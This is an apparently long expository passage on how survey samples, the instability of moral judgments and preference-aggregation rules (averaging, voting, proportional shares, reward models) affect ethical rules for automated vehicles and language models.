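A real case of this problem arose in 2021, when several American surveys asked people whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared the results with the government's count of vaccinations.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
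|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margin of error included the official count in 10 of 11 rounds. The official count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by at least 14 points.

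Both large surveys reweighted their samples. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not education, and people without a four-year degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. They were also less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the error. But the Household Pulse adjusted for education and ethnicity and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political loyalties and living in the countryside also affected who answered. The Household Pulse did not record people's politics, so nobody could adjust for that.

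The researchers also tested how much the smaller survey's accuracy depended on its more thorough weighting. They reweighted one of its March rounds by age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey did. That round then overestimated vaccination by two percentage points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. The smaller survey's greater accuracy seems to have come mainly from how it recruited people. Ipsos, the polling company, contacted people by post from a list of addresses and provided tablets and internet access to those who had none at home.

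The Household Pulse survey was biased even though the Census Bureau chose households at random. The bureau could choose only from households for which it had a phone number or email address, about 81% of those on its list, and many of the chosen households did not respond. In Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA*, one of the researchers warns that even random samples can be badly biased by "who is willing or able to respond". A survey meant to represent the public's views on crash dilemmas would face the same difficulty, especially if the questionnaire is long and distressing.

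These biased surveys often got comparisons wrong as well. Both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate correlated at only 0.31 with the official ranking, although this improved to 0.78 by May. Druckman and Kam's defence does not apply to these comparisons, because nobody had randomly assigned people to a state or a month.

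### Saying how far a result reaches

Bradley and colleagues argue that once a survey no longer represents its population, the researchers who use it must give other reasons to trust it, such as evidence that whatever kept people out of the sample is unrelated to their answers. This is compatible with Druckman and Kam's view that the burden of proof falls on critics, because their view concerns experiments. It is reasonable to presume that a randomised experiment on students has found a real effect until somebody names a characteristic that would change it, but not that students' preferences match the public's. A goal function for public roads depends on what the public prefers, so the burden of proof falls on its designers.

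In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality". Authors would say which population they expect their findings to apply to and why, and do the same for their materials and procedures. If a later study of pensioners finds something different, readers can then tell whether the new result contradicts the original claim or falls outside its scope.

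A statement of constraints would have been useful in the Dutch study. Gros and colleagues limit their function to university students and similar populations, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the data reflect the preferences of "a Dutch population". They would have had to choose between these two claims. They might have written that they expect most Dutch adults to prefer an injury to a death, but make no claim about how heavily people over 54 would weigh a victim's age. They could also have mentioned the written format of the scenarios.

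Druckman and Kam think critics worry too much about who takes part in a study and too little about its setting. They describe a study in which political messages had much less effect once participants could choose whether to receive them. Similarly, even a perfectly representative sample could give misleading answers if a survey presents a crash as a list of attribute levels and that list is too unlike a real crash.

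Justifying the choice of population requires some idea of why people answer as they do. Dominik Deffner, Julia Rohrer and Richard McElreath argued in 2022 that generalising from one population to another is a problem of causal inference. They recommend drawing a diagram of what influences the answers and marking where the populations differ. Researchers can then use the diagram to judge whether the available data can support the generalisation.

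In the invented example, 40% of religious students supported the rule, compared with 25% of other religious people. Strictly religious people may be less likely both to attend university and to support the rule. If so, the researcher could measure how strict people's beliefs are and reweight by that, provided her sample includes some strict believers. Alternatively, university itself may change religious people's minds. Even strict believers on campus would then answer differently from strict believers elsewhere, and no reweighting of students would recover the public's view. The researcher could not tell from the student data alone which explanation is right.

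To find out whether there is a gap, she has to ask some non-students too, which is why Druckman and Kam recommend running studies on both groups. Samples of 200 religious students and 200 randomly chosen religious non-students would be enough to detect a gap of 40% versus 25% about nine times in ten.

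## Whether demographically similar people share moral views

If students held similar moral views, a student sample would at least give a clear answer for students. The Dutch choice experiment offers little sign of such agreement, since Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.29. Gros and colleagues conclude that moral preferences are diverse even in fairly homogeneous groups. They may be right, but an alpha that low can have several causes, some of which have little to do with people's values.

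### What the figure measures

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two answers to the same scenario differ. Expected disagreement is how often two answers differ when they are drawn from all the answers, regardless of scenario.

Suppose participants chose the left-hand and right-hand options equally often overall, ignoring the few who chose neither. Two answers picked at random then differ half the time, so expected disagreement is 0.5. For alpha to be 0.29, observed disagreement must be 0.71 × 0.5, or 0.355. If every scenario divides people in the same proportions, and a share p choose the more popular option, two people differ with probability

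2 × p × (1 − p) = 0.355,

which gives a p of about 0.77. An alpha of 0.29 therefore matches scenarios that split about 77 to 23. That is a large majority, although 0.29 sounds like hardly any agreement.

The split also limits how accurate any single rule can be. A rule that always gives the more popular answer would match 77% of the answers, and no rule could match more. The limit is lower if some scenarios divide people more evenly than others. For example, alpha would also be 0.29 if participants were unanimous in 29% of the scenarios and evenly split in the rest, but the best rule would then match only about 65% of the answers. The Dutch model's accuracy of 63.8% looks better against these limits than against 100%. Gros and colleagues suggest that including interactions between attributes might improve the model, but this could add at most about 13 percentage points.

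Alpha also depends heavily on the questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the comparisons. For instance, one patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the other would gain five years and had no dependents. In three others, the advantages were more evenly balanced. By the same calculation as above, alpha would be about 0.98 for the easy comparisons and 0.09 for the hard ones, although the same 52 people answered both.

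None of the Dutch scenarios mixed mild and severe physical harm, which left out the questions most likely to produce agreement and made the set harder than a random selection would have been. The low alpha therefore partly reflects the choice of scenarios, and it doesn't show that students disagree about most of what a car does.

### Two camps or one hesitant crowd

Even for a fixed set of questions, very different groups can have the same alpha. For example, two groups of 100 people might each face a series of scenarios in which a car must hit either a young person or an old one. In the first group, 77 people always spare the young person and 23 always spare the old one. In the second, everyone is unsure but leans towards the young person, sparing them 77% of the time.

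| | Two stable camps | Like-minded but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Split in each scenario | 77 to 23 | about 77 to 23 |
| Alpha | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | 100% | 65% |
| People who spare the young in all of ten such scenarios | 77% | 7% |

The first two rows cannot distinguish the groups, so researchers must either repeat questions or study the pattern of each person's answers. The difference matters when writing a rule. In the group with two camps, a car that always spares the young would override the same 23 people every time. In the other group, it would do what everybody usually wants.

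Gros and colleagues favour something like the first explanation, writing that people hold "legitimately different moral values" and arguing that low agreement need not mean poor data. Their participants passed attention checks, seldom chose "neither", and gave answers that the model could predict better than chance. This is good evidence against careless clicking, but people can be inconsistent even when they are trying hard. The model's accuracy doesn't help decide between the explanations, because a model that always predicts the popular answer would be right equally often in both groups.

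The paper also reports that participants switched between the left and right options in 56% of consecutive choices. This shows that they did not just keep clicking on one side, but it does not rule out random answering, because someone choosing at random would switch about 50% of the time. The questionnaire repeated at least one choice, which allowed a better test, but the published results do not give the share of participants who answered it the same way both times.

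Participants' answers to later questions give the authors' interpretation some support. Asked about environmental harm, 23% said that a vehicle should never consider it and 9% said that it always should. For moral responsibility, 8% said never and 15% said always. People with opposite principles will probably keep disagreeing however often researchers ask them. But these groups are small, with about 20 people against eight on environmental harm, and they too answered only once. Participants also had limited confidence in their choices, with 66% feeling "somewhat" confident and only 8% very confident.

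### How often people contradict themselves

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, directly measured how inconsistent people's moral judgments are over time. They asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to rate on a seven-point scale whether a character should kill one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. About a week later, participants rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

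Almost half of the ratings changed. Most changes were small, but in 14% of cases (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma) the participant switched sides, for example from saying that the character should act to saying that he should not. These switches were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few. A third of participants switched sides on exactly one dilemma, a fifth on two or more, and 46% on none.

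To test whether these people had changed their minds by thinking about the dilemmas during the week, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the questions a third time and got usable answers from 241 people. Someone who has found a good reason to change sides should tend to stay there. But the odds of changing sides between the second and third rounds were nearly five times as high for people who had already done so between the first and second. People who said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. This suggests that most of the changes did not come from reflection, though the evidence is not conclusive because people often misjudge why they change their minds.

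In the available comparisons, people don't seem steadier about other moral questions than about dilemmas as extreme as killing one person to save five. For these dilemmas, the correlation between answers in the first two rounds was 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list figures from 0.44 to 0.82 for other moral questionnaires.

The kidney study followed people more closely, with up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons each over two weeks in its larger experiment. The six easy and hard comparisons appeared twice in every session. Participants chose the same patient more than 99% of the time in the easy comparisons and between 86% and 88% of the time in the hard ones. Only five of the 52 people chose the same patient every time in all six.

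Carelessness does not seem to explain this. Participants could correct each choice after making it, but they did so in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In one hard comparison, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. People's answers varied most when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be indifferent, in which case her way of deciding could be stable even though her answers vary. The patients would still have reason to object if her choice between them changed from day to day.

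*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results from a larger study. Its analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions of choosing between kidney patients, each described by eight characteristics. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and those who took more characteristics into account tended to be less consistent. More than 1,400 people took part, but most failed attention checks or did not finish three sessions, so those who remained may be more careful than average.

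This study also found that some participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on, while others changed in no clear direction. A machine's designers would want to follow changes that came from reflection and ignore those that came from tiredness, but it can be difficult to tell them apart from choices alone. Someone who starts by balancing six characteristics and ends up looking only at years of life gained may have worked out what matters to her, or she may have grown tired of the survey.

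### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

These figures allow an estimate of how much of the disagreement in the kidney study came from inconsistency. In one of the hard comparisons, 63% of answers favoured one patient and 37% the other, so two answers from different people would differ about 47% of the time. If every participant had chosen her usual patient 86% of the time, two answers from the same person would differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The actual figure was closer to 20%, because some people were perfectly consistent while others chose each patient nearly equally often.

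Two-fifths of the variation in answers therefore came from people changing their answers between occasions, and three-fifths came from lasting differences between people. The other two hard comparisons give similar results. This is a rough calculation from published averages, but it suggests that neither imaginary group in the table is realistic. People hold different views and also apply them inconsistently when a case is close.

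If the Dutch students contradicted themselves as often as the participants in these studies, inconsistency would account for between two-fifths and just over half of their disagreement. The lower estimate uses the 14% reversal rate in the dilemmas about killing one person to save five. The higher estimate uses the 20% rate in the kidney comparisons, which the researchers had chosen to be controversial. Either way, Gros and colleagues are right that the students held different views, but those views probably differed less than an alpha of 0.29 suggests.

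Boerstler and colleagues' own comparison seems to show even smaller differences between people. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often two models predicted the same choice of patient across all possible comparisons. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time, while models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. The researchers were surprised that the gap of about six percentage points was so small.

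This gap probably understates the real difference, because the two figures come from different amounts of data. The models compared across sessions each used about 60 answers, while the models compared across people each used all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Models based on few answers disagree partly because they are less accurate. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed list of rules, models from different sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time. If the models of different people had also used one session each, they would probably have agreed less than 73.4% of the time.

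### The same answer for different reasons

People who choose the same option may also have different reasons for it, and so disagree about the next case. In interviews with 20 Americans, Keswani and colleagues used two of the comparisons on which people had wavered in the earlier kidney study. The participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other, and explained how they had decided.

Most of them thought the time a patient had spent on the waiting list mattered, but they disagreed about why. Some saw a long wait as a sign that the patient urgently needed a kidney. Others wanted to compensate for years of suffering on dialysis, or thought it fair to serve people in order. These reasons often favour the same patient. They conflict when somebody who joined the list last month is about to die, because urgency favours that patient while serving people in order favours those who joined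 earlier.

Participants also held patients responsible in different ways. Some asked about drinking or smoking because it might predict whether the patient would look after a new kidney. Others thought a patient who had ignored warnings deserved lower priority. A patient who drank heavily for years and then stopped would satisfy the first group but not the second. But almost everyone said, without being asked, that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation were irrelevant.

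Half of the participants used cut-off points or other rules that a simple weighted sum does not capture. Interviewers had told them that a patient on dialysis lives five to ten years on average, and some then counted waiting time only once it reached five years. Such a person ignores the difference between one year and four but cares a great deal about the difference between four and six, so her choices appear inconsistent under a model that gives every year the same weight. Some of the apparent noise in such a model may therefore come from people consistently following rules that it cannot represent.

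The 20 people differed in age, education and politics, so the interviews cannot show whether a group of similar people would reason more alike.

### Models that let people differ

The Dutch researchers fitted one set of weights to everybody. Two more elaborate models let the weights differ, and both rely on each participant making many choices.

A mixed logit model assumes that each weight varies across people, often along a bell curve, and estimates the average and the spread. If the researchers knew one person's weights, they could calculate the probability of each of her choices and multiply these together. Since they don't, a computer draws many possible sets of weights, does the multiplication for each and takes the average:

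probability of one person's choices = average over possible weights of (P₁ × P₂ × … × P₂₄)

Here P₁ is the probability of her first choice given a set of weights, P₂ is that of her second, and so on. The computer then looks for the averages and spreads that make everyone's choices most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of each person's choices together allows the model to distinguish groups that consistently disagree from individuals who choose inconsistently. If most people spare the young in all ten relevant scenarios and a minority never do, a wide spread in the weight for age makes those choices far more probable than a narrow one.

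The spread of people's preferences can matter as much as the average. Suppose the average penalty for harming a younger adult instead of somebody over 80 is 1.77 points, the figure in the Dutch table. If individual weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 12% of people would rather spare the older person. With a standard deviation of 3, about 28% would. A model with one weight for everybody cannot distinguish these cases.

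A latent class model instead assumes a small number of hidden groups, each with its own weights. It estimates the weights and the size of each group, along with the probability that a given participant belongs to it. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one of which spares the young 80% of the time and the other 30%. A participant who spares the young in five scenarios out of six almost certainly belongs to the first group. The probability is

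(0.8⁵ × 0.2) ÷ (0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.3⁵ × 0.7) ≈ 97%.

The researchers must choose how many groups to look for. Adding groups nearly always improves the fit, so they normally use a criterion that penalises extra weights. Even then, finding three groups does not prove that three distinct moral outlooks exist, because the model can divide a smooth range of opinion into groups, much as one could sort people into three classes by height.

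Mixed logit and latent class models both need a lot of data. In the Dutch experiment, 87 people made 837 choices in critical scenarios, or about ten each. A group with a fifth of the participants would have only 17 members and about 170 choices, and the researchers would have to estimate a dozen or more weights from those choices. Gros and colleagues therefore leave both models to future work. Gros's thesis also relies on multinomial logit, which uses the same weights for everyone.

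With enough answers from each person, researchers can fit a separate model for each one without assuming that people fall into groups or that their preferences follow a bell curve. Boerstler and colleagues did this for kidney allocation, and in the larger experiment their models predicted an average of 89% of each participant's choices. This isn't directly comparable with the Dutch figure of 63.8%, because most of the kidney comparisons were random and many would have been easy. The method is also demanding, and only 29 of the 82 recruits answered all 600 questions.

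For vehicle dilemmas, researchers have data from more people but fewer answers from each. Keswani and colleagues mention two teams that used the Moral Machine's data to train models of both individual and group judgments. A session on that site had only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate one visitor's weights well unless the model also uses other visitors' answers.

### What demographics can explain

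None of these models requires data on a participant's age or education. Once researchers estimate how people's weights differ, they can check whether people with similar weights also have similar backgrounds. Two findings suggest only a weak connection. The Moral Machine's researchers found no sizeable effect of any personal characteristic, and Hanel and Vione found that students varied among themselves about as much as other people did.

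A characteristic can explain almost none of the variation in people's answers and still reverse the majority. Students and the public might therefore give a machine different rules even though background explains so little, so it can still matter whom researchers ask.

Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size support a rule for automated vehicles. Overall support is 50%, so the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Support in each group differs from overall support by 0.05, so the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 1% of the variance (0.0025 ÷ 0.25), even though the majorities of the two groups disagree about the rule.

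| Support in one group | Support in the other | Variance explained by group | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 1% | opposed |
| 80% | 70% | 1.3% | both in favour |
| 90% | 60% | 12% | both in favour |
| 70% | 30% | 16% | opposed |

Two groups in which 90% and 60% of people favor an option differ far more than two groups at 55% and 45%, but only the second pair would choose different rules by majority vote. The share of variance explained measures how well a person's group predicts her answer, while a majority vote depends only on which side of 50% each group falls. Small differences between groups therefore matter most on questions that divide people nearly evenly, and less for strong preferences such as saving more lives, where a gap of a few points leaves a large majority in both groups.

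The same example shows that people in the same group may be about as likely to disagree as people in different groups. Two members of the group with 55% support give different answers 49.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% for one person from each group. Restricting a sample to one group would make its members barely more likely to agree with one another, but it would change the majority's answer. A researcher who recruits only students to get more uniform opinions could end up with a sample that is as divided as the public but has the opposite majority.

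When people answer inconsistently, their background seems to influence their answers less than it does. If two-fifths of the variation in answers comes from people contradicting themselves, as in the hard kidney comparisons, lasting characteristics can explain at most the remaining three-fifths, though 1% would still be a small part of that.

Several small differences can also add up. Students are younger than the general public, less often married, and in many places perhaps less religious. If three such characteristics each shifted support for a rule by four percentage points in the same direction, support in a group that differed on all three would be 12 points away from everyone else's, although each characteristic alone would explain very little.

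Students also differ among themselves. In the Norwegian money games, generosity differed between male and female students, and between business students in Bergen and other students in Oslo. Suppose the groups with 55% and 45% support were students from two faculties. A sample with 70% from the first faculty would show 52% support on average, and one with 70% from the second would show 48%. The majority view in the sample could therefore depend on where researchers recruited the students.

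Gros and colleagues want researchers to test whether more diverse samples agree less. A fair test would give students and a mixed sample the same scenarios, because the choice of scenarios strongly affects alpha. It would also repeat some scenarios a week or two later to measure how often people in each sample contradict themselves. Researchers could then compare how often pairs of students and pairs from the mixed sample disagree, after allowing for that inconsistency.

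## How a divided population's answers are turned into one decision

Researchers who know exactly how a population divides still have to combine its conflicting answers into one decision. This is aggregation, the last of Seth Baum's three choices, and it can matter as much as the choice of participants. Two reasonable ways of combining the same answers can let different people get their way, and it is easy to miss that choosing between them is a moral decision.

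### Letting models of people vote

Some of the Moral Machine's creators helped build the best-known system for turning people's conflicting answers into one decision. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should do what people would vote for. There is no time to hold a vote just before a crash, so the system predicts the votes from earlier answers. A car would use it only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

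The researchers started with 18.3 million answers to Moral Machine dilemmas from 1.3 million people, about 14 each. They described every outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many children it involved and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Next, they fitted a separate model to each person's answers. Like the Dutch choice model, it scores an outcome by adding up weighted attributes, but here everyone has her own weights. If β stands for one person's weights, and x and z for two outcomes, the probability that she prefers x is

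P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z).

Here β·x is the score she gives to x, and Φ is a bell-curve formula that turns a tie into 50% and a one-point lead into 84%.

The third step replaces 1.3 million sets of weights with their average, because a car could not process all of them in time. In the last step, the system applies a voting rule to the preferences the average model predicts. In practice, the car only has to score each option using the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

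### What the guarantees cover

Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. Plurality picks the option with the most first places, the Borda count awards points for every place in a ranking, and Copeland's rule counts how many other options an option beats head to head. But Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under the average model, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first under all three rules. The same holds for any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking.

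They also prove that, with the Borda count or Copeland's rule, removing a losing option does not change the winner. For example, if a car would brake when it could also swerve left or right, it will still brake when a parked lorry blocks the way to the right. A third result is that, for every option, averaging the voters' weights brings the summary's score as close as possible to the average of the voters' scores.

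These results don't guarantee that the car does what most voters want. The first two describe an imaginary electorate whose rankings come from the average model, and the third is about scores rather than votes. Suppose 70 people's models score option A one point above option B, and 30 people's models score B three points above A. The average model scores B 0.2 points higher, although A would win a vote by about 59 to 41. In this model, a three-point lead means only that a person would almost always choose B, so the system gives extra influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more about the outcome.

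On 3,000 new dilemmas, the average model picked the same winner as a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is a good result, but it compares the average with the models' votes, not with people's. The individual models may not predict people's votes accurately, because fourteen answers per person are very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten attributes, models fitted to 30 answers per person led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 92.4%.

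More answers per person would help predict individual choices. In a later project on distributing food donations in Pittsburgh, a few dozen people voted, many of them making as many as 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences predicted about 90% of their choices. The simulation that tested averaging has a more serious limitation. It drew everybody's weights from a single cluster, so it doesn't show what happens when a population divides into camps.

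### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population with two camps. All members of a camp have the same weights, and the researchers give both camps' weights the same overall size, so neither camp gains influence by answering more consistently. All kinds of trade-off are equally common.

One can picture each camp's weights as an arrow starting from the same point. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the camps disagree. The average arrow lies between them, closer to the majority's, and

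minority's share of disputed cases = (angle from majority to average) ÷ (angle from majority to minority).

The table applies this formula to minorities of two sizes.

| How often the camps disagree | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of cases | 20% | 40% |
| 50% of cases | 16% | 37% |
| 83% of cases | 6% | 26% |
| 94% of cases | 2% | 11% |

Averaging people's honest answers always gives a minority less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups' preferences diverge. Feffer and colleagues reasonably see this as unfair. But averaging is still better for the minority than a majority vote on each case, because in this model the minority would never win a disputed vote.

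### Two camps and two samples

The same model shows how the choice of sample and aggregation rule together affect the decision. Suppose camp X cares only about how badly people are hurt, and camp Y cares only about whether the car obeys the law. They disagree when the less harmful manoeuvre is also the less lawful one, which happens in half of all cases.

In a student sample with 80% in camp X, the average weights are 0.8 for harm and 0.2 for legality. The car then follows camp Y only if the two manoeuvres differ more than four times as much in legality as in harm. If the disputed cases are spread evenly by angle, from 0° (the manoeuvres differ almost entirely in harm) to 90° (almost entirely in legality), the car follows camp X up to about 76°, the angle whose tangent is 4. This covers 84% of the disputed cases.

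Now suppose only 40% of the public is in camp X. The weights become 0.4 and 0.6, and camp X wins only up to about 34°, or 37% of the disputed cases. Between 34° and 76°, the students' car and the public's car act differently, so the choice of sample changes the outcome in about 47% of disputed cases.

| Aggregation rule | Disputes X wins, student sample | Disputes X wins, public | Disputes decided differently |
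|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 84% | 37% | 47% |
| Majority vote on each case | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Averaging is less sensitive to the sample than majority voting here, but that depends on the numbers. A sampling error changes the result of a majority vote only if it changes which camp has the majority, whereas any such error changes some decisions under averaging. If 60% of the public were in camp X, majority voting would give the same result for the students and the public. Averaging would decide 84% of the disputes in camp X's favor with the students and 63% with the public, so 22% would still be decided differently.

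These figures also apply to a goal function like the Dutch one. Gros and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everyone's choices instead of building individual models. In this example, their method would give harm and legality the same proportions of 80 to 20 or 40 to 60. Real students don't form two uniform camps, and if members of both camps sometimes contradict themselves, the case-by-case votes will be closer than the example implies.

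### When people misreport

So far everyone has answered honestly. But camp X, with 80% of the student sample, could claim to give legality a weight of about −0.25, as if it preferred breaking the law. If camp Y answers honestly, the average weight for legality is

0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0,

and camp X now wins every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither camp could do better by changing only its own report, the majority gets its way in every dispute. In the example, camp Y's best reply is to keep telling the truth, which gains it nothing. If the camps are close in size and nearly opposed, no equilibrium exists, and each camp always has a reason to change its answers again. For a 40% minority, this happens once the camps disagree in about 77% of cases.

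Strategic answers can thus turn averaging into majority rule. Feffer and colleagues argue that this can happen without people coordinating, but people would need to know how large the camps are and which side the average falls on. Dutch students earning a few euros for a questionnaire had little reason to find out, but a motoring club or a cyclists' association responding to an official consultation might have reason to.

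Some rules resist this kind of manipulation. Designers could take the median of each weight instead of the mean, so that a single person has nothing to gain by lying. But with 80% of the sample in camp X, the median weight for legality is zero, so the majority wins every dispute without lying. Designers could instead use the weights of one person chosen at random. Everyone then does best by answering honestly, and each camp's chance of prevailing equals its share of the population. But if the draw happens only once, a camp with 20% support has a one-in-five chance of controlling every car. Drawing again at each crash avoids this, but pedestrians then can't know in advance what a car will do.

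### Separate rules for regions or groups

Some disagreement would disappear if people could live under different rules. Suppose two regions are the same size, and camp X makes up 80% of one and 20% of the other. A single averaged rule decides half of the disputes in each camp's favor. With a separate averaged rule in each region, the average person gets her way in 71% of disputes, but someone in the local minority gets her way in only 16%, down from 50%.

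This is possible for vehicles, because everyone on a given road falls under the same rule. Besides the trouble at borders, it requires more data, because each region needs a good sample of its own. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that the more finely researchers divide a population, the fewer answers they have for each part.

Separate rules for social groups do not work on a shared road. If a car carrying a member of one group is about to hit a member of another, somebody still has to decide whose rule applies. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing their single average with a small number of models, much as in a latent class model. That would describe the population better, but they do not say how the car should combine the models when their outputs conflict.

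A language model can more easily treat groups differently, since it can give two users different answers to the same question. According to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), developers can train a model to adjust its behaviour to a list of preferences, so that users choose their own balance between, for example, safety and helpfulness. This resembles the ethical knob for cars, but it endangers bystanders less when the user only wants advice. The main danger then is to the user, who may hear only views she already holds. Guessing her preferences from her age or nationality is also unreliable, because people with similar backgrounds often disagree.

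### Proportional shares of decisions

A rule could divide the decisions among groups of voters instead of blending their views within each decision. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) study rules under which 20% of the voters get their way in at least 20% of the decisions if they support the same options every time. Roughly speaking, one of these rules reduces people's influence over the next decision each time they get their way.

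The researchers tried these rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a model for each of 197 countries and gave each model one vote on 100 decisions about which countries strongly disagreed. They also trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from each country, and in 84% of the decisions it chose the option with the most votes. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. However, giving each country one vote is an odd form of equality, because a small island gets as much say as India.

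In simulated populations, proportional rules produced lower average satisfaction than a rule that always chooses the most popular option. The difference was almost negligible for one of the proportional rules when Chandak and colleagues applied it to ballots from US general elections, but that rule requires all the decisions to be known in advance. No proportional rule can completely prevent people from gaining by misreporting their preferences.

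Letting groups take turns deciding how a car handles each crash would be hard to defend. Two identical crashes could end differently because it was another group's turn, and a pedestrian who dies gains nothing if her group decides the next case. It makes more sense to divide policy questions among the groups. If a regulator had to settle ten questions, such as whether age counts and when a car may cross a solid line, a group with 20% of the voters could get its way on at least two. Every car would then follow the same fixed rules. However, methods for dividing decisions this way treat the questions as independent, so the resulting rules may not fit together well.

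### Protected minimum claims

People can have a proportional share of influence over a decision and still be harmed by it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects disagreement about how to align AI with an older dispute in social choice over whether to maximise total welfare or protect minorities from harm. A protected minimum helps protect minorities by ruling out some options before anyone adds up the scores. The German ban on using personal features in crash decisions works this way.

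Dividing risk more fairly can mean that more people die. In the Moral Machine researchers' example, one program for automated cars cuts deaths from 80 passengers and 20 cyclists to 15 passengers and five cyclists. Another program might kill one passenger and 17 cyclists, which is two fewer deaths in total but leaves cyclists hardly safer than before. A rule that each group's deaths must fall by at least half would exclude the second program, and two more people would die. Many people would probably accept those two deaths for a fairer division of risk, but they would disagree about how many extra deaths are acceptable.

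A vehicle can follow rules of this kind if someone decides what it should do when every available manoeuvre breaches a minimum. Learning from surveys how much protection a minority needs is harder. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an option that gives everyone two units of benefit with one that gives half the people three units and the other half one. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's benefits instead of adding them favours the even division (2 × 2 against 3 × 1).

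To apply such a rule, researchers need to know how strongly people feel. If each person makes only one comparison, a 50–50 result could come from a population that is indifferent or from one that is strongly divided. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases. The Dutch participants made 24 choices each, so their answers may contain some of this information, but a model with one set of weights for everybody doesn't use it.

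### One answer or several

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on people's judgments. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developers train the language model to give answers that score highly. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with ideal data, this scoring ranks answers as a Borda count would, by how often people prefer each answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

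Training that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others favours compromises. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The training therefore favours B, although a majority prefers A. The result can also change for no good reason. If three reworded copies of B are added, and people like them exactly as much as the original, B's average falls to 58% and the training favours A, whose average is still 60%.

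Real scoring models have another weakness, because one formula has to fit all the comparisons at once. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even when everybody prefers the first. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. It also covers weighted sums fitted to everyone's pooled choices, the kind of model the Dutch study used. Averaging separate models has an advantage here, because if every person's model scores A above B, the average does too.

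Sometimes majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that then spreads its choices over all three answers instead of picking one arbitrarily. Different users of a chatbot would then get different answers, which may be acceptable, but a car would again be deciding by lottery.

An adviser does not have to pick a single answer. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims for pluralistic alignment, the goal of having language models represent disagreement. If asked whether a city should have more car-free streets, a model could describe the range of positions people hold, answer from a stated point of view (such as that of people with limited mobility), or give each answer as often as the population does.

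Each aim has a drawback. A model that sets out the range of positions leaves the user to decide, and its developers have to judge which positions belong in the range. A model that adopts a point of view may produce a stereotype of it. A model that matches the population's frequencies can be right about the population as a whole but wrong about every group within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's illustration, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option, and a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

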